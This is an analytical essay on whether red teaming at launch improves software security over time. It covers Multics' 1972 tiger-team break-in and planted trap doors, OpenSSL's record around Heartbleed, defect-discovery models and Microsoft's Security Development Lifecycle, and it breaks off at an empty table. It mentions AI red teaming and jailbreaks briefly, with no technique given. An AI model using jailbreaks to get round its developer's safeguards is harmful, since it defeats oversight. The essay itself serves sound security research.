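# Does red teaming a technology at launch improve its long-run security record?

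## The claim and how to measure a security record

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. According to a Microsoft article on its own AI testers, the term dates from the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which a red team played the Soviets and a blue team played the United States and its allies. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) briefly traces how computer security specialists adopted the term and developers of generative AI then took it up. Software engineers also have an older term for much of the same work, the penetration test, which is a time-limited attempt by hired or in-house experts to break into a system.

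Launch-time red teaming takes place shortly before a product's release, while the findings can still delay or change the release. Tori Westerhoff, a director of Microsoft's AI red team, explains on the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the team attacks a product before it ships and acts as an "indicator light", while other people build the repairs.

Many people in government and industry expect early attention to security to make a technology more secure for years. They say the makers of software and the internet released their products before securing them, and that the makers of AI still have time to do better. Testing this view against history requires defining a few more terms.

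A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. For example, a program might respond to a request with too much of its memory, revealing stored passwords to a stranger. A vulnerability is latent while it is in released software and the software's maker doesn't know about it. It is a zero-day if someone discloses it or uses it in an attack before a fix exists. Flaws that become public usually get an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, normally with one number per flaw. The vendor announces the fix in a security bulletin, which may cover several vulnerabilities.

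### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

In a November 2023 interview with Reuters, Jen Easterly, then head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), complained that the world had come to accept products that ship full of vulnerabilities for customers to patch. Ljunggren's *AI threat demands new approach to security designs* quotes her as saying, "We can't live in that world with AI." The same day, agencies from 18 countries endorsed British-developed guidelines on AI security. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, interprets those guidelines as making red teaming a condition of responsible release.

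Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that people built the internet without security in mind, and that this was still roughly true in the 1990s and 2000s. He contrasted this with AI and encryption that can withstand quantum computers, where "you can actually set the standards at the beginning."

Easterly's model is the car industry after the 1960s, where seat belts and crumple zones saved more lives than any response to accidents. Lai and Spring, in the CISA blog post *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, ask for security at every stage from the first idea to the product's retirement. Neither piece proposes that a test at launch would be enough on its own. Easterly's evidence, in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, is mostly about the failure of patching software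 after the fact. In 2007 MITRE, the secretariat of the CVE catalogue, named 13 types of software defect "unforgivable", and ten of them were still on its 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous. This suggests that patching has not worked well, but a top-25 list always has 25 entries, so a type of defect can stay on it while becoming rarer. The comparison is not evidence for or against testing before release.

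The best statement of the opposing view long predates the debate about AI. In a July 2005 magazine column, *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?*, Gary McGraw, then chief technology officer of the software consultancy Cigital, endorsed testing in moderation but called the usual exercise a "too-little, too-late" attempt to tack security on. In a standard test, he wrote, the testers find one or two problems and exploit them as fully as they can. The customer fixes those holes and feels better, but the system may be no more secure. The testers also have a short, fixed amount of time. Most importantly, they arrive at the end, when the budget and schedule leave few ways to repair deep flaws.

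McGraw (2002) cited figures from the engineering company TRW that put the cost of fixing a defect at over $10,000 during testing or maintenance, compared with less than $1,500 during requirements, design or coding. These figures cover software defects in general and may not hold for security flaws, but the higher cost of late fixes explains why a team that learns of a design error a month before release tends to patch around it.

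Others were harsher. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* summarises a list by Marcus Ranum, a firewall pioneer, that includes "Penetrate and Patch". Schneier's *A Month of Browser Bugs* reports Eric Rescorla's argument that finding and fixing holes wastes effort because so many remain. Schneier's example is a researcher who published a browser flaw every day for 31 days. 25 of the flaws were in Internet Explorer, and Schneier guessed that the researcher could have continued indefinitely.

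How much launch testing helps depends largely on how many serious flaws the product has. If it ships with 20 and testers find 10, an attacker's work becomes much harder. If it ships with 2,000 and they find 10, the work is hardly any harder, and the next attacker will almost certainly find a flaw the testers missed. Testers at launch cannot tell from their findings alone which situation they are in.

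McGraw still recommended penetration testing. It examines a system in its real setting, including firewalls, which a code review cannot do. In a 2006 mailing-list post, he ranked it third among his recommended practices, but called it "a bad way to *start*" on software security. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) went further and called the approach essential. The disagreement is therefore over what a late test achieves when few other security practices are in place. It has since returned with AI. According to Siposova's *Rethinking AI Red Teaming and the Future of AI Security*, a report from the DEF CON hacker conference concluded that AI red teaming had not made systems more secure, and criticised it using the old phrase "penetrate and patch".

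### Three versions of the claim

People who promise a better security record may mean any of three things:

1. The product has fewer serious flaws on the day it ships (the safer-launch claim).
2. People discover flaws in it at a lower rate for years afterwards (the fewer-flaws claim).
3. Attackers succeed against it less often over its whole life (the fewer-attacks claim).

The claim that red teaming makes a product safer at launch is the easiest to support. If a tester finds a serious flaw and a developer repairs it without adding another, the product launches with one fewer serious flaw.

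The fewer-flaws claim holds only if the testers either remove a large share of the latent vulnerabilities or teach the developers something that changes the code they write next. Most products keep growing after release, and testers at launch cannot examine code added later.

The claim that red teaming leads to fewer attacks depends partly on people the maker does not control. Customers may delay installing fixes, and attackers pick targets for their own reasons. A product with few flaws can still have a bad record on attacks, because one latent vulnerability in a critical place is enough.

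### What the common measures miss

Ciaran Martin, who is optimistic about early standards, told Microsoft Research that metrics about what works in cybersecurity are "very, very hard to come by". Boards ask how much harm a measure will prevent and at what cost, and their security chiefs struggle to answer. Even so, several kinds of numbers are widely used.

The simplest measure is the number of security bulletins, which depends on how many fixes a vendor puts in each one. In November 2007 Jeff Jones, a security strategist at Microsoft, published a comparison of browsers that counted vulnerabilities fixed since Firefox's launch in 2004. He found 87 in Internet Explorer and 199 in Firefox. *Microsoft Report on IE Security Draws Mozilla Rebuttal* (Vaas, 2007) reported the reply from Mozilla, Firefox's maker. Mozilla spokesman Mike Shaver doubted that Jones had counted each fix separately, since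 one Microsoft advisory could contain as many as seven. He also argued that more fixes don't imply a less secure browser, just as American dentists fixing more teeth than African ones doesn't imply that American teeth are worse.

Mozilla's second objection matters more here. Window Snyder, its security chief, pointed out in Mozilla's *Critical Vulnerability in Microsoft Metrics* (2007) that Microsoft's public count left out the flaws found by its own staff and hired penetration testers. Microsoft fixed those flaws in service packs and major updates without listing them, while Mozilla published the flaws it found internally as well as those reported by others. A vendor that doesn't disclose its internal finds therefore looks safer than one that tests equally hard and publishes them. In *Building and Breaking the Browser*, Snyder (2007) noted that headlines counting repaired bugs reward vendors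 for not disclosing them.

Snyder preferred to measure how long users stay exposed. A *Washington Post* reporter counted 284 days in 2006 when attack code for known, unpatched critical flaws in Internet Explorer was public, compared with nine for Firefox. Each company had chosen the measure on which it did better. Days of exposure are useful for judging how fast a vendor responds, but they don't measure how many flaws the product had at launch.

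Counting CVEs instead of bulletins only partly solves the packing problem. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the bodies that assign CVE numbers should consider whether two problems can be fixed independently before treating them as two vulnerabilities. This leaves room for judgment, and many of these bodies are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. Other databases follow different rules. Christey and Martin, who maintained two of the large catalogues, warned in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) that the same ten vulnerabilities might get one identifier in one database and ten in another. In an extreme case, one firm counted the 2014 Heartbleed bug in the encryption library OpenSSL as 210 vulnerabilities, while the speakers at a 2015 conference talk counted one and some in the audience said three, according to bubbva's notes on the talk,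 *BHUSA15* (2015).

Who happens to be searching affects the count at least as much. Christey and Martin describe a lone researcher who used a rudimentary method to produce a visible spike in one class of flaw in August 2008, and a pair who sharply raised the count for a single product from 2012. A new counting policy can have the same effect. According to Jericho's *The Linux CNA* (2024), the Linux kernel's developers gained the right to assign CVE numbers to their own flaws on 13 February 2024. The Linux kernel project's *CVEs* page explains that because almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable, the team is "overly cautious" and numbers any bug fix that it identifies as a potential security issue. An article at LWN, a Linux news site, defends the team as careful to number only flaws with a possible security risk. Either way, Linux CVE counts from before and after that date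 reflect different policies and aren't directly comparable. The same caution applies to the jump in CVE counts in 2026, when people began using AI tools in the search. Geer, a security analyst, says that CVE is a dictionary of known flaws and can't serve as an index of the state of security.

Counting only the flaws that attackers use gets closer to what people fear. Geer (2019) assumed for argument's sake that attackers weaponize about one vulnerability in 200, which he thought was probably a cautious figure. He agreed with the researcher Dave Aitel that skilled people were scarcer than usable flaws. If so, the number of exploited flaws depends on how many capable attackers exist and what they want, and a product can look secure because nobody has tried to attack it. (Geer wrote before AI tools could do some of that skilled work.) The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

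The fewer-attacks claim is ultimately about damage, which is the hardest measure to tie to a product's quality because losses depend on how many people use the software, what they use it to protect and how quickly they install patches. A single disaster can also cause more damage than a decade of small incidents.

Even crude vulnerability counts are scarce for AI models. Goldman (2025), in *AI security risks are in the spotlight*, reported that no public database of language-model vulnerabilities existed, although other software had had such databases for decades. The CVE rules also fit AI models awkwardly. They advise against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, a description that arguably covers many jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse).

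### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

The OpenSSL library encrypts traffic between browsers and a large share of the world's websites. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read private keys and passwords from a server's memory. It exposed an estimated 24 to 55 per cent of popular encrypted sites. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, reconstructed what happened to the library before and after Heartbleed.

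Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL's record looked good. Walden counts 64 reported vulnerabilities up to the end of 2013, or four a year over sixteen years. The project began reporting them only in 2002, so the average from 2002 to 2013 is a little over five a year. But the project had no full-time developers, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had almost 1,500 unanswered issues. Few people were looking for vulnerabilities. From 2014 to 2016 many people looked, and they found and fixed 91, about 30 a year. Of those, 86 were already in the code before Heartbleed, when few were being reported.

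OpenSSL began to improve in 2014, but judging it by the yearly count of vulnerabilities would suggest that it collapsed that year. Dividing the count by the amount of code, a common way to allow for big programs having more room for error, does not fix the measure. Walden gives the size of each version in program statements and the number of vulnerabilities known in it by the end of 2019. The last column below is calculated from those two figures.

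| Version | First release | Last release | Statements | Known vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.6 | Sept 2000 | March 2004 | 47,025 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 0.9.7 | Dec 2002 | Feb 2007 | 60,442 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0.9.8 | July 2005 | Dec 2015 | 73,837 | 103 | 1.39 |
| 1.0.0 | March 2010 | Dec 2015 | 91,765 | 92 | 1.00 |
| 1.0.1 | March 2012 | Sept 2016 | 100,415 | 127 | 1.26 |
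| 1.0.2 | Jan 2015 | Dec 2019 | 107,862 | 94 | 0.87 |
| 1.1.0 | Aug 2016 | Sept 2019 | 100,957 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 1.1.1 | Sept 2018 | Sept 2019 (latest in Walden's data) | 116,486 | 8 | 0.07 |

Version 0.9.8 appears nine times as flawed as 0.9.7, although it was only about a fifth larger. This is most likely because 0.9.7 went out of support in 2007, seven years before the intensive search began, so its remaining flaws were never found. Version 1.1.1 had been out for little more than a year when Walden's data end, which left little time to find its flaws. The drop between 1.0.2 and 1.1.0 may reflect the developers' cleanup of the code in between, but 1.1.0 also came out just as the wave of discoveries was ending.

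Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of a project's security. A lower count is therefore not enough to show that security improved. From 2017 to 2019 the count fell to 22, or 7.3 a year, almost the same as the 7.0 a year in the last four years before Heartbleed. This could mean that people had lost interest in searching, but two other facts make a real improvement more probable. Automated tools were now probing the library continuously, so people were finding vulnerabilities at a similar rate despite what was almost certainly a much more intensive search. The average severity score also fell, from 5.45 in the four years before Heartbleed to 4.18 in 2017 to 2019. However, Walden has no direct measure of search effort, and the small number of flaws found in new code partly reflects how little time anyone had had to find them.

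### Why cause is hard to establish

Even if OpenSSL did become safer, we can't tell from Walden's data which change was responsible, because nearly everything changed at once. An industry fund and private donors paid for four full-time developers. The team grew from two main developers to fifteen members and began to require a review of every code submission. It deleted 315 source files, many of which supported obsolete systems and insecure old protocols, and reformatted the rest. The number of unit tests, which automatically check individual parts of the program, rose from 42 to 152 between versions 1.0.1 and 1.1.1. The team also began routine fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program masses of malformed input until it fails. Fuzzing found all sixteen of the vulnerabilities that have a reported method of discovery. Outside auditors examined the code twice.

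Walden fits one trend line to the months before a given date and another to the months after, then checks for a jump between them. This method clearly shows that the code's complexity fell in early 2015. It cannot show how much each of a dozen reforms introduced together contributed to better security, and Walden did not apply it to the vulnerability counts.

Every comparison between tested and untested products has the same difficulty, because no vendor releases the same product both with and without red teaming. Firms that pay for serious testing also tend to train their programmers and respond faster to reports, so testing may explain little of their better records. Microsoft's well-known before-and-after figures, for example, come from a period when the company was overhauling its whole way of making software. The bias can also make testing look less effective than it is, since a sensible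 firm tests the products that worry it most, and those may go on to have worse records than the ones it didn't test. Popular products draw more attackers and researchers, which raises their counts regardless of quality.

An audit of OpenSSL 1.1.1 shows how little a single release can tell us about the effect of launch-time testing. Before the version shipped in September 2018, auditors found two flaws that would have let an attacker take a server offline, and the developers fixed both before release. This supports the claim that testing makes a launch safer, but only for those two flaws. By the end of 2019, the version had eight known vulnerabilities. Nobody can say how many it would have had without the audit, or whether the project's own fuzzing would have caught the two flaws anyway.

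Two other versions of the library, Google's BoringSSL and the OpenBSD project's LibreSSL, may offer a better comparison. Their developers copied OpenSSL's code shortly after Heartbleed, so all three projects started with much the same flaws and then handled them differently. Walden planned to compare OpenSSL with BoringSSL but left that to later work.

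## What a test before release finds and what it leaves behind

In March 1972 the US Air Force began a long attempt to break into Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer. Researchers at MIT had conceived it in 1965 with security as a main goal, and the computer maker Honeywell sold it. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share Multics at the Pentagon, because running a separate computer for each level of secrecy wasted perhaps $100 million a year. People at MIT were already using the system, so the test preceded a sensitive installation rather than a first release. But the attackers published their findings, which few organisations allowed at the time.

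Paul Karger, a second lieutenant, and Roger Schell, a major, carried out the attack with support from the research organisation MITRE. Both had worked on Multics at MIT and had left months before anyone proposed the test. Karger and Schell explain in *Thirty Years Later*, their 2002 retrospective, that Honeywell had turned down an Air Force proposal to strengthen Multics because it considered the system secure enough. The Air Force ordered the attack to get evidence that it wasn't. They used no privileged accounts on the MIT machine. They could read the source code, as could any other user there. They debugged their attacks on a duplicate system at the Rome Air Development Center before trying them at MIT.

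*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) reported vulnerabilities in the hardware, software and operating procedures. Tom Van Vleck, a Multics developer, describes the most damaging one on the website Multicians. When a program calls the supervisor (the privileged core of the system), it passes memory addresses, such as where to put the result. The supervisor can write almost anywhere, so it has to check that the program has permission to use those addresses. One disused interface, left over from a thesis project, handled its addresses wrongly, and the team used it to make the supervisor modify itself. They then installed a tool that could read any file and copied the password file. Van Vleck had scrambled each password by squaring it and discarding some bits. The team could reverse this by trying a few hundred values, and they showed him his own password at a meeting.

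The team also planted trap doors, pieces of hidden code that let their author back in later. The first was in the Honeywell 645, the older Multics machine, and opened only for someone who supplied a secret key. Honeywell was phasing out the 645 and never distributed that trap door. The second was in MIT's development system for the newer 6180, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Karger and Schell had made it harmless, though changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their 1974 report contained a hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when a security audit at General Motors turned up an odd error message. Van Vleck writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180 Multics, but Karger and Schell's account is more convincing because they name the routine they altered and say they checked that the Pentagon had received it.

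### What the developers changed

The developers repaired all the flaws in the report before the Air Force published it, and they replaced the password scrambler. They also looked for related flaws. Jerry Saltzer of MIT and his colleagues wrote post-mortems of repaired flaws, which Clark (1977) later collected in *Ancillary Reports*. For each flaw, Saltzer wanted to know how it got in, why nobody had caught it, whether it broke a design principle and whether there were others like it.

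In February 1973 Saltzer described a flaw in which a user could give the supervisor an address that pointed to a second address, which the supervisor didn't check. A systematic audit of the supervisor's entry points had found about 30 other errors in checking addresses. The 6180 removed this whole class of error by checking every address in hardware at the moment of use.

It's unclear how much the attack contributed to that hardware. Van Vleck writes that the break-in led MIT researchers to propose it. But Karger and Schell's report cites a 1972 publication on the 6180's protection hardware, and their work began only in March of that year, so the design may predate the attack.

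The clearest result of the attack was a set of security enhancements. These included mandatory access controls, which limit who can read a file and which the file's owner cannot override. Honeywell shipped the enhancements to every customer, so Multics application developers had to make their programs work with them. The enhanced system earned a high government security rating in 1985, and some admirers say it never needed a security patch afterwards. Cryptosmith's *Multics was flawless?*, written by a former Honeywell employee, doubts that claim.

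### What a tiger team cannot show

In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell argued that a "tiger team", an older name for a red team, can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none. If the team fails to break in, the owner learns only that these people didn't find a way in with the time they had.

Two of the flaws in Multics's privileged procedures had been there since at least 1967, according to Clark's collection. Honeywell's quality checks also missed the trap door in the Pentagon's copy of Multics. In 2002 Karger and Schell wrote that testing is "utterly useless" for finding malicious code that responds only to a key the testers don't know. They still thought testing could find other flaws worth repairing, and by then Karger worked in an ethical hacking group at IBM.

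In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell also argued against correcting insecure operating systems with patches. They thought the weakness was too fundamental, and that developers had to rebuild the system around a small core, the reference monitor. This core would have to resist tampering, check every access to data and be small enough for someone to prove it correct. The most privileged part of Multics held about 157,000 words of code and fixed data, with 1,201 entry points, and MIT's Victor Voydock judged it too large and complex to audit by reading it all. A joint project set out to redesign it, but in August 1976 the Air Force ordered its computer security work to stop. Nobody ever rebuilt Multics in the way that Karger and Schell recommended.

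MIT's experience with the repairs was more encouraging. In January 1974 Saltzer and his colleagues noted that no security problem found so far had required a change to the overall design, and that the repairs had been conceptually simple. So patching can work well on known flaws when the underlying design is sound. Karger and Schell were more worried about undiscovered flaws, and we can learn little about those by counting easy repairs.

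Their retrospective also describes buffer overflows, a kind of flaw that the Multics testers rarely had to look for. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to take control. By 2002 this was one of the most common ways to break into a computer, yet the published history of Multics security problems contains essentially no examples. Karger and Schell give much of the credit to PL/I, the language most of Multics was written in. A PL/I programmer has to specify a maximum length for every string of text, and the compiled program automatically cuts or pads the text to fit. In C, the language behind most later operating systems, a string continues until the next zero byte, so a careless copy can run past the end of the space set aside for it.

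The hardware also helped, because it would not run data as instructions and it stored temporary data in an order that made an overflow likely to land in unused memory. Karger and Schell say these features made overflows much less likely but not impossible. Multics had far fewer users and attackers than later systems, which could also explain a short list of such flaws. But people who examined Multics closely found dozens of errors of other kinds, so lack of attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

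### How much a short test removes

A simple model with invented numbers gives some idea of how many flaws a test will miss. Suppose a product has 110 flaws just before launch. Ten are easy, and testers discover each at a rate of 0.1 per tester-week, so one person has roughly a 10% chance of finding any given one in a week. The other 100 are hard, with a rate of 0.001 each.

The chance that testers miss a flaw is e^(−rate × effort). Five people testing for four weeks (20 tester-weeks) would miss an easy flaw 13.5% of the time (e^−2) and a hard one 98% of the time (e^−0.02), leaving about 1.4 easy flaws and 98 hard ones. The table compares this with longer tests. Its last column assumes that outsiders spend 1,000 tester-weeks searching in the first year.

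| Tester-weeks before launch | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Discovery rate at launch, per tester-week | Flaws outsiders find in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1.10 | 73 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 98 | 0.23 | 63 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 96 | 0.11 | 61 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 90 | 0.09 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 37 | 0.04 | 23 |

The 20-week test removes about 11 flaws, which reduces the number outsiders find in the year after launch by 14%, from 73 to 63. However long outsiders keep looking, the reduction can't exceed those 11 or so flaws. The proportional effect is much larger at launch, when the discovery rate is 79% lower than before the test, at 0.23 flaws per tester-week instead of 1.1. If outsiders spread their work evenly over the year, they find about three flaws in the first week instead of the ten they would have found without the test. A second 20 weeks of testing would find only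 about three more flaws.

In the model, developers repair every flaw without adding another, and nobody adds code after launch. Insiders and outsiders also search equally well, which may underrate the insiders, since they have the source code and can talk to the people who wrote it. If insiders were ten times as effective, their 20 weeks would count as 200, and outsiders would find 52 flaws in the first year. That drop of 29% is still modest, though it is twice the drop when both groups search equally well.

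Anderson makes the same point about commercial software in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Dozens of employees may test a large product for months, but tens of thousands of outsiders may then try the beta version, a trial release before the final one. He argues that even if access to the source code made each employee 100 times as effective, the outsiders' work would soon have "swamped" theirs.

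### Why returns diminish

If all the flaws in a program were equally hard to find, the failure rate would fall exponentially as testing went on. In *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball set out to explain why large programs improve much more slowly. They start from Adams's study of IBM mainframe operating systems, whose data showed that after t tests, the chance that the next test fails is about k/t, where k is a constant. As a result, a program that has to run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least about 10,000 hours of testing.

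This happens because some flaws in a large program are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are about as many flaws with discovery rates between 0.01 and 0.1 as there are between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on down the scale. The density of flaws with rate ε is then k/ε. Each flaw contributes to the remaining discovery rate its own rate ε multiplied by its chance of having survived the tests, e^(−εt). The flaws near rate ε therefore contribute (k/ε) × ε × e^(−εt), or k × e^(−εt), and adding this up over all rates gives k/t.

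After t tests, the testers have found nearly all the flaws with rates well above 1/t and hardly any with rates well below it. Clearing the next band of flaws takes ten times as much testing, and that band contains no more flaws than the last. Brady and colleagues also prove what they call a version of Murphy's law, that testing removes no more flaws than it must for the program to pass its tests.

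Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction [of software]*, published a related result that holds whatever the flaws' individual failure rates are. If a program starts with N flaws and each is repaired as soon as it causes a failure, the program's expected failure rate after t hours of use is at most N/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. A single flaw with failure rate λ contributes an expected λ × e^(−λt) to that total. This contribution is largest when λ equals 1/t, where it comes to 1/(e × t), so N flaws together contribute at most N/(e × t).

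In the worked example, the limit after 20 tester-weeks is 2.0 discoveries per tester-week, far above the actual 0.23. After 1,000 tester-weeks the limit is 0.040, close to the actual 0.037, because by then the hard flaws contribute the most. Doubling the testing effort always halves this worst-case limit. But the limit applies to how often the program fails, and a program that seldom fails may still contain many flaws.

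Large differences in how hard flaws are to find seem to be normal. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that failure rates roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They tested parts of the argument on a European Space Agency program of over 10,000 lines and found a fairly good fit. For several IBM and Stratus products, they report standard deviations of 2.6 to 3.5 in the natural logarithm of the failure rate. With a standard deviation of 3, a flaw one standard deviation harder to find than the typical one takes about 20 times as long to find, so the hundredfold gap in the worked example is not extreme.

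These studies concern ordinary software faults, and most of the theory assumes that testers choose inputs at random. Anderson argues that the theory also applies to security flaws if there are enough of them for the statistics to work. He cites Rescorla, who studied vulnerability databases and found that the supply of flaws shrinks very slowly as people discover them.

Attackers don't choose inputs at random, though, which probably makes the outlook for launch testing worse. Brady and colleagues observe that a test team usually improves a program quickly and then finds little more, but a different tester who takes over often soon finds more important flaws. The first team's results are a poor guide to the parts of the program it didn't exercise. Brady and colleagues recommend having several teams work in parallel. In security, the next tester may also be much more motivated than the last.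 Anderson gives the example of Sky, a television company that encrypted the channel showing *Star Trek* in the early 1990s. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. He thinks evaluators paid by the vendor are often nowhere near as good as people like these.

### Whether the easy flaws matter most

A defender of launch testing can reply that the yearly total of flaws is the wrong measure. Many attackers have little skill or patience and depend on easy flaws, which are the ones a short test removes.

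The model supports this up to a point. An attacker who gives up after a week of searching has a 67% chance of finding at least one flaw in the untested product. After the 20-week test, the chance falls to about 20%, which would be low enough to make many people look for another target. But an intelligence agency, which may need only one flaw, can spend 100 tester-weeks searching and should expect to find about 11 in the tested product, compared with 20 in the untested one.

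The reply is also weaker for attackers who don't search at all. Anderson wrote in the early 2000s that most attacks over networks used vulnerabilities that were already published and had a patch available. Once a skilled researcher publishes a flaw that is hard to find, anyone can use it against customers who haven't installed the fix. In the model, outsiders find 63 flaws in the tested product during its first year, and any of these could reach unskilled attackers. Removing the easy flaws is therefore most valuable in the first weeks, before outsiders have published much.

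All these calculations assume that finding one flaw doesn't help anyone find the others, but often it does. Anderson describes the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs, which few outsiders examined for some 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more. Developers can use the same effect, as in the MIT audit, which turned up about 30 related errors. Suppose that the flaws from the 20-week test led the developers to a few common mistakes, and that correcting these removed half of the remaining hard flaws before launch. Outsiders would then find about 32 flaws in the first year instead of 63, without a longer test.

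## How Microsoft turned test findings into a development process

From 2002, Microsoft tried to achieve this larger effect across the whole company, after two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) embarrassed it. Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs* dates the first alert about the Code Red worm to 13 July 2001 and cites an ABC News figure of more than 300,000 infected Windows computers in two weeks. Another worm, Nimda, followed. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reported that a senior analyst at the research firm Gartner was advising companies to consider alternatives to Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's web server.

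Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in the company's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he gave Bill Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, a book he had written with a colleague, at the end of a meeting. Gates emailed the following Monday that he had read it and loved it. A few days later another executive, Craig Mundie, proposed that the company concentrate on security, privacy, reliability and business practices.

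On 15 January 2002 Gates told all employees that security would take precedence over new features. Cherry (2002) noted in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the other two because it came from the top of the company. The Register printed the memo and suggested it might be "another PR smokescreen".

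### From security pushes to the SDL

In February 2002 Microsoft pulled more than 70 development teams off their projects for security training, according to a timeline by eWeek. A slide on the USENIX website, citing *The New York Times*, puts the number of programmers at 7,000. In March the company delayed the server system later released as Windows Server 2003.

After the training, Microsoft ran "security pushes", in which a whole product team spent a concentrated period looking for flaws in its own code. The teams modelled threats, reviewed code and ran security tests, including penetration tests. Lipner and Howard (2005) call the timing a "historical accident" in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. Windows Server 2003 was nearly finished when Gates wrote his memo, so any review had to come late. During the pushes, teams did in a short time what should have been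 done throughout development.

Steve Lipner knew the older approach well. In *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, he said that he began working on security at MITRE in 1970 and that Microsoft hired him to run the team that handles flaws in released products. He and his colleagues spent the next two years turning the pushes into a permanent routine, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Microsoft launched in July 2004.

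Microsoft made the SDL mandatory for any software that would handle personal or sensitive information, run in an organisation or connect to a network. In *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005), Howard said this covered about 90% of the company's products. One exception was a series of games for young children.

### The steps of the lifecycle

Lipner and Howard thought that few computer science graduates arrived ready to write secure software, so engineers on covered products had to take security training every year. Each product team also had an adviser from Microsoft's central security team, called a "security buddy," who stayed with the project from its start until release.

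During design, the team lists the product's attack surface, meaning the parts an outsider can reach and try to misuse. It tries to shrink this surface by switching off features most customers don't need and giving the rest as few privileges as possible.

The team then models threats. For each component, it lists what needs protecting, which interfaces give access to it, what an attacker could do through them and how likely that is. It chooses a countermeasure for each threat, such as encrypting data. Reviewers and testers can also use the finished list to see which code needs the most attention.

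While writing the code, programmers follow standards that replace risky ways of handling text and memory with safer ones. Scanning tools then read the source code without running it and flag patterns that often cause flaws, such as buffer overflows. Programmers also review the code themselves, because the tools miss many errors. Fuzzing tools catch some of the rest. The team has to build or configure a fuzzer for each file format and network protocol, so it uses the threat model to help decide which to test first.

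The team holds a security push once the product has all its features and customers are trying the beta version. The practice began by accident, but Microsoft kept it because it let the team examine the finished product, including old code carried over from earlier versions.

Two to six months before the product is complete, the central security team conducts a Final Security Review. The reviewers question the product team and re-examine bugs it had dismissed as harmless. They also check whether the product is vulnerable to flaws recently reported in similar software. A major release gets a penetration test, sometimes with help from outside contractors.

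After release, staff investigate how each reported flaw got into the product. They may fix a single error, add a check to the scanning tools or order a review of a whole subsystem. Saltzer had asked much the same questions about flaws in Multics. Microsoft built the answers into the training and tools of thousands of programmers working on other products.

### Penetration testing as a gauge

Lipner and Howard gave penetration testing a small part in the process. They wrote that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security" and considered threat modelling, code review, scanning tools and fuzzing much more thorough. They wanted the penetration test to help show whether a product was ready for release. If it found many flaws, the earlier stages hadn't worked, and the team should go back and redo them rather than fix only those flaws and ship.

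This partly addresses McGraw's complaint about late testing, because a team can go back and change its design or training in response to the findings. It also requires managers who will accept a delay. Lipner and Howard say the 2002 security pushes disrupted plans and schedules and would have been much harder without support from top management.

A long list of findings is good evidence that the earlier work was poor, but a short list could come from a secure product, a weak test or a product whose flaws are hard to find. In the invented example from the previous section, a 20-week test finds about 11 flaws, about nine of them easy. If earlier work had already removed all ten easy flaws, the same test would find about two flaws and leave 98 hard ones. Lipner and Howard accepted that the final review could not find every remaining flaw.

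The consensus of Microsoft's central security team was that threat modelling was the most valuable step in the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), though the team acknowledged that this ranking rested on opinion. Bug counts can't settle the matter, because good threat modelling prevents some flaws from being introduced at all. Microsoft also had not yet removed any step from the SDL, so it had no experience of what happened without one.

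### The before-and-after figures

Soon after Gates's memo, *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), published on Schneier on Security, offered a guide to judging Microsoft's progress. Microsoft's own figures began to appear in 2004. Early that year, in a post for Microsoft, Howard quoted a progress report by Gates that compared Windows Server 2003 with its predecessor, Windows 2000. The report also compared the database SQL Server 2000 and the mail server Exchange 2000 before and after each product's Service Pack 3, a bundle of fixes that included the results of that team's security push.

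In 2005, Naraine reported 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003. In a November interview published by Microsoft, Howard gave a percentage for vulnerabilities instead of bulletins. Microsoft's review of the year, published in December, included vulnerability counts over a longer period. Jeff Jones, whose browser comparison Mozilla had disputed, later compared Windows Vista with Windows XP, as Computerworld reported.

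| Products compared | What Microsoft counted | Period | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
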